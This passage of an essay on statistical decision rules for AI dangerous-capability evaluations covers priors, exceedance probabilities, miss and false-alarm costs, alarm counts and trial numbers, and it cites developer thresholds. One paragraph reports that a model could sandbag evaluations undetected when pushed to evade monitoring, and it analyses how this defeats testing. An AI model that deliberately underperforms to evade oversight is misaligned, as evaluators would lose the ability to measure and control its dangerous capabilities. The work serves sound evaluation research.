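Developers expect a new car to be at least as safe as the old one, so the old car's safe record is evidence that the new one is safe. They also expect a new AI model to be at least as capable as the old one, so the old model's failures are only weak evidence of how dangerous the new one could be. If the evaluator can defend only the assumption that θ has not fallen, the 40 failed attempts on The Last Ones place no upper limit on θ for Mythos Preview. If an earlier model had passed the threshold, however, the evaluator would have good reason to assume that its successor had too.

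### Who should set the prior

A developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate of its dangerous capabilities, and it can lower the estimate considerably through its choice of prior. For 3 passes in 10 trials, the MAP estimates in the table of earlier failures range from 0.06 to 0.30, and a developer could offer a reason for each.

A prior can be wrong even when the developer sets it in good faith. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where thorough safety assessments before operation turned out to be badly mistaken. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) says that expensive analyses of this kind are often wrong, and he does not attribute this to human wickedness. An outside evaluator should therefore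 set the prior, or at least one of its own, even when it trusts the developer. But the evaluator may not be fully independent if it relies on the developer for access to unreleased models.

Fixing the prior before the test prevents anyone from adjusting it to suit the result. The evaluator would have to record which earlier attempts count and how much, what token budget makes them comparable, how probable a real advance is, and what result would show that the prior doesn't fit. Zou and Liu fixed the rules for one of their tests in advance, and had to report only partial success. A prior fixed in advance can still be wrong. An evaluator who had committed to counting all 40 failures would have had to accept an estimate of 0.06.

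Publishing the result under several priors deals with that problem. For Mythos Preview, a report could give the raw count of 3 successes in 10 trials, along with posterior means of 0.33 under a uniform prior, 0.25 under the mixture prior and 0.08 under a prior that counts all the earlier failures. Readers could then see that whether the estimate exceeds a threshold of 0.2 depends on how well the old models predict the new one. They could also apply their own prior to the raw count.

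The evaluator can also work out how many attempts would settle a disagreement. If two priors have the same weight, a + b, the gap between their posterior means after n attempts is the original gap multiplied by

(a + b)/(a + b + n)

as Ergun and colleagues show. Suppose the developer expects a success rate of 0.05, an outside evaluator expects 0.5, and each gives their expectation a weight of ten trials. After ten attempts their estimates will still be 0.23 apart, and they would need 80 attempts to come within 0.05 of each other. If both agreed beforehand to a weight of two, 16 attempts would be enough.

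## Which number should decide whether a threshold has been crossed?

Once evaluators have tested a model and chosen a prior, the developer still has to decide, for example, whether to release the model or strengthen its safeguards first. The examples so far compared an estimate of the success rate θ with a numerical threshold c, but leading developers mostly define their thresholds in words, which leaves open how much evidence is enough.

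### How developers define their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The policy recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become much more likely. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision.

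The threshold for automated AI research does include numbers. A model passes it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if AI capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice their earlier rate and automated research is a plausible cause.

Applying these numbers still requires an estimate. AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber time horizons fell from 8 months to 4.7, which means progress became about 1.7 times as fast, but the speed-up ranges from 1.6 to almost 2 depending on which model AISI leaves out. Anthropic's threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, not one set of cyber tasks, but a broader measure would also be uncertain.

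OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could create new ones (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how often the model must succeed. According to the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI left out the details of its capability evaluations. By August 2026, the company was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

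OpenAI applied two standards of proof to GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model. It tightened security and paused any work on it that didn't yet meet the new requirements. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold.

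The evidence for the September decision included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 newer flaws. Experts also tested the model on a hardened browser, where it found unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI did not give a score at which a model becomes Critical.

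"Cannot rule out" resembles an upper bound on the model's capability that is still above the threshold. Concluding that the model meets the threshold requires evidence that its capability is probably above it. The first standard is much easier to satisfy, particularly after a short test. For example, ten straight failures aren't enough to rule out a success rate of 0.25 with 95% confidence.

If a threshold concerns what a model *can* do, evaluators may not need to estimate its success rate θ, because one genuine success shows that θ is above zero. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence by how often the procedure would report a success from a model that lacks the capability. If that false success rate is 1%, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100. Evaluators have to check for cheating first, since AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.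 The choice between ML and MAP matters only when the threshold depends on how often or how reliably a model succeeds.

### How many passes should raise the alarm?

Suppose an evaluator treats a model as dangerous if its success rate on one task is above 0.2. With a fixed number of attempts and a fixed Beta prior of the kind used so far, each extra pass raises both the ML and the MAP estimate, so using either estimate amounts to setting a minimum number of passes at which the model is treated as dangerous. With ten attempts and the Beta(1, 9) prior, that minimum is 3 under ML and 4 under MAP.

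The next table shows how often each alarm count would flag models with different true success rates, assuming independent attempts.

| True success rate | 1 or more passes | 2 or more | 3 or more (ML) | 4 or more (MAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40% | 9% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 26% | 7% | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 62% | 32% | 12% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 62% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 95% | 83% | 62% |

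Switching from ML to MAP lowers the chance of catching a model with a true rate of 0.4 from 83% to 62%, and the chance of a false alarm for a model with a true rate of 0.1 from 7% to 1.3%. An evaluator could get the same results without a prior by keeping the raw rate and raising the threshold to 0.36. MAP with a threshold of 0.15 flags the same models as ML with a threshold of 0.2.

The better alarm count depends on how common dangerous models are and how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, with a true pass rate of 0.4, and the other 900 have a rate of 0.1. An alarm at 3 passes misses about 17 dangerous models and raises about 63 false alarms. An alarm at 4 passes misses about 38 and raises about 12 false alarms. The lower count is better if a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

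A single alarm count doesn't work when tests differ in length. Under the Beta(1, 9) prior, MAP requires 4 passes in 10 attempts but 22 in 100, so the raw pass rate needed for an alarm falls from 0.40 to 0.22. ML requires 3 passes in 10 attempts and 21 in 100.

### The cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm

An evaluator can include these costs in the decision directly. Let p be the **exceedance probability**, the posterior probability that θ is above c. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs R units. If the evaluator acts, the expected cost is 1 − p, because acting is a mistake only when the model is below the threshold. If the evaluator does nothing, the expected cost is p × R. Acting is cheaper when

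p × R > 1 − p

which gives

p > 1/(1 + R)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the evaluator should act when p, the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, is above 0.5. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off falls to 0.25.

*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives the same rule for approving a factory's production process. Kaur's version of the rule is that a developer should deploy a model only if the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1/R.

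For a Beta posterior with whole-number parameters, the exceedance probability is a sum of binomial probabilities. After 3 passes in 10 with a uniform prior, the posterior is Beta(4, 8). The probability that θ is above 0.2 equals the probability of at most 3 passes in 11 attempts with a true pass rate of 0.2, which is 0.84. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the calculation uses 19 attempts instead of 11 and gives 0.46.

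The next table applies the rule to each result. The "act if" columns show how many times worse than a false alarm a miss must be before the evaluator should act.

| Passes in 10 | p, uniform prior | Act if R is above | p, Beta(1, 9) prior | Act if R is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 10.6 | 0.01 | 68 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 2.1 | 0.08 | 11 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.2 | 0.46 | 1.2 |
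| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Suppose an evaluator considers a miss R times as bad as a false alarm. After 3 passes in 10, an evaluator with R = 3 should act under either prior, while one with R = 1 should act under the uniform prior but not under Beta(1, 9). The two priors lead to the same decision for any R above 1.2. After only one pass in 10, they lead to different decisions for any R between about 2 and 11.

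A point estimate isn't enough to make this decision. A model that passes 1 of 10 attempts and one that passes 10 of 100 both have an ML estimate of 0.10, which is also the MAP estimate under a uniform prior. But the exceedance probability is 0.32 after the short test and about 0.005 after the long one. With R = 3, the evaluator should act on the first result but not the second.

MAP can be especially misleading with a mixture prior. In the earlier mixture example, the MAP estimate for Mythos Preview was 0.06, well below a threshold of 0.2, but the probability that the true value exceeds the threshold is 0.57. The evaluator should therefore act even if a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

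When misses are extremely harmful, ten attempts may be too few to affect the decision. At R = 100, the cut-off is about 1%. Even if all ten attempts fail, the exceedance probability is 8.6% under the uniform prior and 1.4% under Beta(1, 9), so the evaluator should act whatever the result. Clearing the model would take 20 straight failures under the uniform prior or 12 under Beta(1, 9).

Rare harmful behaviour requires far more trials. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks missing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and starts with even odds that a model is dangerous. Suppose an acceptable model responds harmfully half as often as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model responds harmfully once in 100 prompts, the regulator needs 915 prompts without a harmful response to clear the model, and if the rate is once in 10,000, the regulator needs 92,097.

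The rule treats every model above the threshold as equally dangerous, so θ = 0.21 counts the same as θ = 0.9. The harm from releasing a model might instead grow in proportion to θ, for example if attackers make a fixed number of attempts and every success does the same damage. Suppose this harm is H × θ, and safeguards prevent all of it at a fixed cost A. The evaluator should then apply the safeguards when the posterior mean of θ is above A/H. The posterior mean is enough to decide because the threshold already includes the relative costs. For 3 passes in 10 with the Beta(1, 9) prior, the mean is exactly 0.20, so an evaluator with a threshold of 0.2 would be indifferent.

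If attackers can retry and need only one success, harm rises steeply at low values of θ and then levels off, so the evaluator would average the probability of at least one success over the posterior. The MAP estimate is not the right summary under any of these assumptions about harm.

The most obvious objection to a cost-based rule is that nobody knows R. A delay hurts the developer directly, while much of the damage from a missed danger falls on other people, so the developer may choose a lower R than the public would. Kaur proposes that evaluators publish the cost ratio and prior odds behind each decision so that others can challenge them. Evaluators may need only a rough value of R. For 3 passes in 10, for example, every R above 1.2 leads to the same decision under both priors in the table.

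R also depends on the action. Running more trials is much less of a burden than delaying a release, so it makes sense at a lower exceedance probability. Suppose failing to investigate a dangerous model is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, and releasing a dangerous model is three times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The cut-offs are then 2% for more trials and 25% for a delay. Under the Beta(1, 9) prior, the evaluator would do nothing after 0 passes in 10, run more trials after 1 or 2, and recommend a delay after 3 or more.

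### Upper bounds

An evaluator who doesn't want to set R can instead compute an upper bound on θ and clear the model only if the bound is below the threshold c. θ has a 95% posterior probability of being below a 95% credible bound, so requiring that bound to be below c is the same as requiring the posterior probability that θ exceeds c to be under 5%. This is equivalent to setting R = 19, so using a conventional confidence level still involves a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. A 97.5% bound corresponds to R = 39.

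A classical confidence bound doesn't need a prior, which makes it harder for a developer to influence, but it produces many false alarms in short tests. The next table uses the exact one-sided 95% bound and a threshold of 0.2.

| Attempts | Most passes that clear a model | False alarms at a true rate of 0.05 | False alarms at a true rate of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 100% | 100% |
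| 20 | 0 | 64% | 88% |
| 50 | 5 | 4% | 38% |
| 100 | 13 | under 0.1% | 12% |

With ten attempts, the bound is 0.26 even if every attempt fails, so the evaluator would flag every model. The evaluator needs at least 14 straight failures to clear a model. This kind of rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to pay for enough trials to show that the model is below the threshold.

A lower bound puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model is dangerous. If an evaluator raises the alarm only when the 95% lower bound is above 0.2, a model has to succeed in at least 5 of 10 attempts to trigger it. This rule would catch a model with a true rate of 0.4 only 37% of the time.

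Neither kind of bound protects against a model that fails on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would hide its ability throughout a test. It would then have at least a 10% chance of failing every attempt, while a safe model would have at most a 100% chance, so no number of failures could reduce the odds of danger by more than a factor of ten. An evaluator who starts with even odds and uses R = 100 needs to reduce them by a factor of 100, so this test alone could never clear the model.

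### Safety margins

Another option is to set the alarm some distance below the real threshold. Engineers call this margin a guard band. Jiang and Yang cite JCGM 106, an international measurement guide, on using guard bands to control the risks of wrongly accepting or rejecting a product.

With a threshold of 0.2 and a margin of 0.1, an evaluator would raise the alarm when the raw rate is above 0.1, or 2 or more passes in 10 trials. This catches 85% of models with a true rate of 0.3, compared with 62% for ML without a margin. But false alarms for models with a true rate of 0.1 rise from 7% to 26%.

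A margin that allows only for noise should shrink as the number of attempts grows. For a model exactly at the threshold, the standard error of the raw rate is 0.04 after 100 attempts. Flagging such a model 95% of the time requires a margin of about 1.645 standard errors, or 0.066. This puts the alarm at a raw rate of 0.134, or 14 passes, the same as with the exact upper bound. After ten attempts, the margin would have to be 0.21, which is larger than the threshold.

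Part of the margin should stay the same size however many attempts the evaluator makes, because a larger token budget or better elicitation after release could raise the true rate. The evaluator has to estimate the size of this part by experimenting with larger budgets and better elicitation, since the pass count contains no information about it.

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend including tasks within a certain margin of the critical difficulty as well as tasks at that level. A developer could then see a model approaching the threshold while it still fails the hardest tasks. Adding these nearby tasks is often more informative than lowering the number of successes that triggers an alarm on a single task that earlier models always failed.

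### More trials near the threshold

The number of attempts an evaluator needs depends mainly on how close the model is to the threshold. Suppose the evaluator wants a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rate is 0.2 and an 80% chance of an alarm if it is 0.3. The standard normal approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.2 × 0.8) + 0.84 × √(0.3 × 0.7))/0.1]²

or about 110 attempts. Exact binomial calculations give slightly more. Reducing the chance of a miss at 0.3 from 20% to 5% raises the requirement to about 200.

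AISI puts the cost of a full-length range run with Claude Opus 4.6 at $85, so 110 attempts would cost about $9,400. Delaying a major release would cost much more, though long runs also take time and computing capacity. The calculation applies only to the success rate on one task, not to ability across a family of tasks.

Smaller differences quickly become impractical to measure, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. Distinguishing a rate of 0.20 from 0.22 with the same error rates takes about 2,500 attempts.

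More attempts don't help when the true rate is exactly at the threshold and the evaluator simply compares an estimate with c. The estimates cluster more tightly around the true rate, but about half of them still fall on each side. Adapted from Jiang and Yang's formula for manufacturing, the probability that the raw rate is above the threshold is approximately

Φ(√n × (θ − c)/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At θ = c, this is Φ(0), or one half, for any n. The MAP estimate and posterior mean approach the same limit.

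More attempts narrow the range of true rates for which the verdict is unreliable. With a threshold of 0.2, the chance of an alarm is between 10% and 90% when the true rate is within about 0.16 of the threshold for 10 attempts, within about 0.05 for 100, and within about 0.016 for 1,000.

An upper bound or a margin moves this range but doesn't remove it. With 100 attempts and a 95% upper bound, the evaluator flags a model at the threshold about 95% of the time, and a model with a true rate of about 0.14 about half the time. This is usually an improvement, because clearing a model at 0.14 does no harm by the evaluator's own definition, and flagging it leads only to unnecessary precautions.

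Models near the threshold may be fairly common. Jiang and Yang found many borderline cases in data on 880 manufactured dimensions and point out that companies may run processes close to a cut-off to save money. An AI developer could have a similar incentive to release the most capable model that avoids extra safeguards.

Evaluators can save effort by testing in two stages. They might run ten attempts, stop if the model passes none or at least six, and otherwise continue to 100. A model with a true pass rate of 0.02 would finish after ten attempts 82% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 would do so 97% of the time. About 3% of models with a true rate of 0.3 would fail all ten and not be tested further, which may be too many if a miss could do serious harm. The evaluators should fix the stopping rule beforehand, so that nobody can stop when the score looks favourable.

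### False alarms and scores that outsiders can check

False alarms become frequent when evaluators test many capabilities. Suppose a model attempts 20 unrelated tasks ten times each, and its true success rate is 0.1 on all of them. If 3 or more passes on a task raise an alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 77%, and requiring 4 passes lowers it to 23%.

OpenAI responded to an alarm about GPT-6 Astra by delaying parts of the model's development and release and adding safety checks. It warned users that these checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI concluded that this alarm was justified, but a false alarm could have many of the same effects.

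Gekker and colleagues add that if evaluations are too strict, people can lose trust in them and ignore a later warning about a real danger. After one pass in ten, this is a good reason not to block a release, but a weaker reason not to run more trials, since another 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 at AISI's price and might show that the alarm was false.

The case for basing decisions on raw scores is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can confirm that 3 successes in 10 trials is above a threshold of 0.2, while checking a MAP estimate also requires judging the prior.

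Many public reports don't allow even this simple check. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about frontier models and found only one harmful-response rate reported with exact numbers of harmful cases and trials. It was for Anthropic's Claude 2, with 4 harmful cases in 328 prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers could therefore calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

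Evaluators can get much of the transparency of a raw score and the advantages of the cost-based rule by fixing an alarm count before the test. They agree on a threshold, a prior and a value of R, then work out how many passes should trigger action. With ten attempts, a threshold of 0.2 and R = 3, the alarm count is 1 under the uniform prior and 3 under Beta(1, 9). Outsiders can dispute these assumptions before anyone knows the result, and afterwards they only have to count the passes. Gekker and colleagues similarly advise that experts settle disagreements about thresholds when they design an evaluation, not when they interpret the results.

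A fixed count leaves out other evidence, such as how many steps a model completes before it fails. Expert tests can also reveal a capability that no benchmark covers, as with the browser attack that contributed to OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra. Developers could therefore always act when a model reaches the count, without treating a lower count as enough to clear it.
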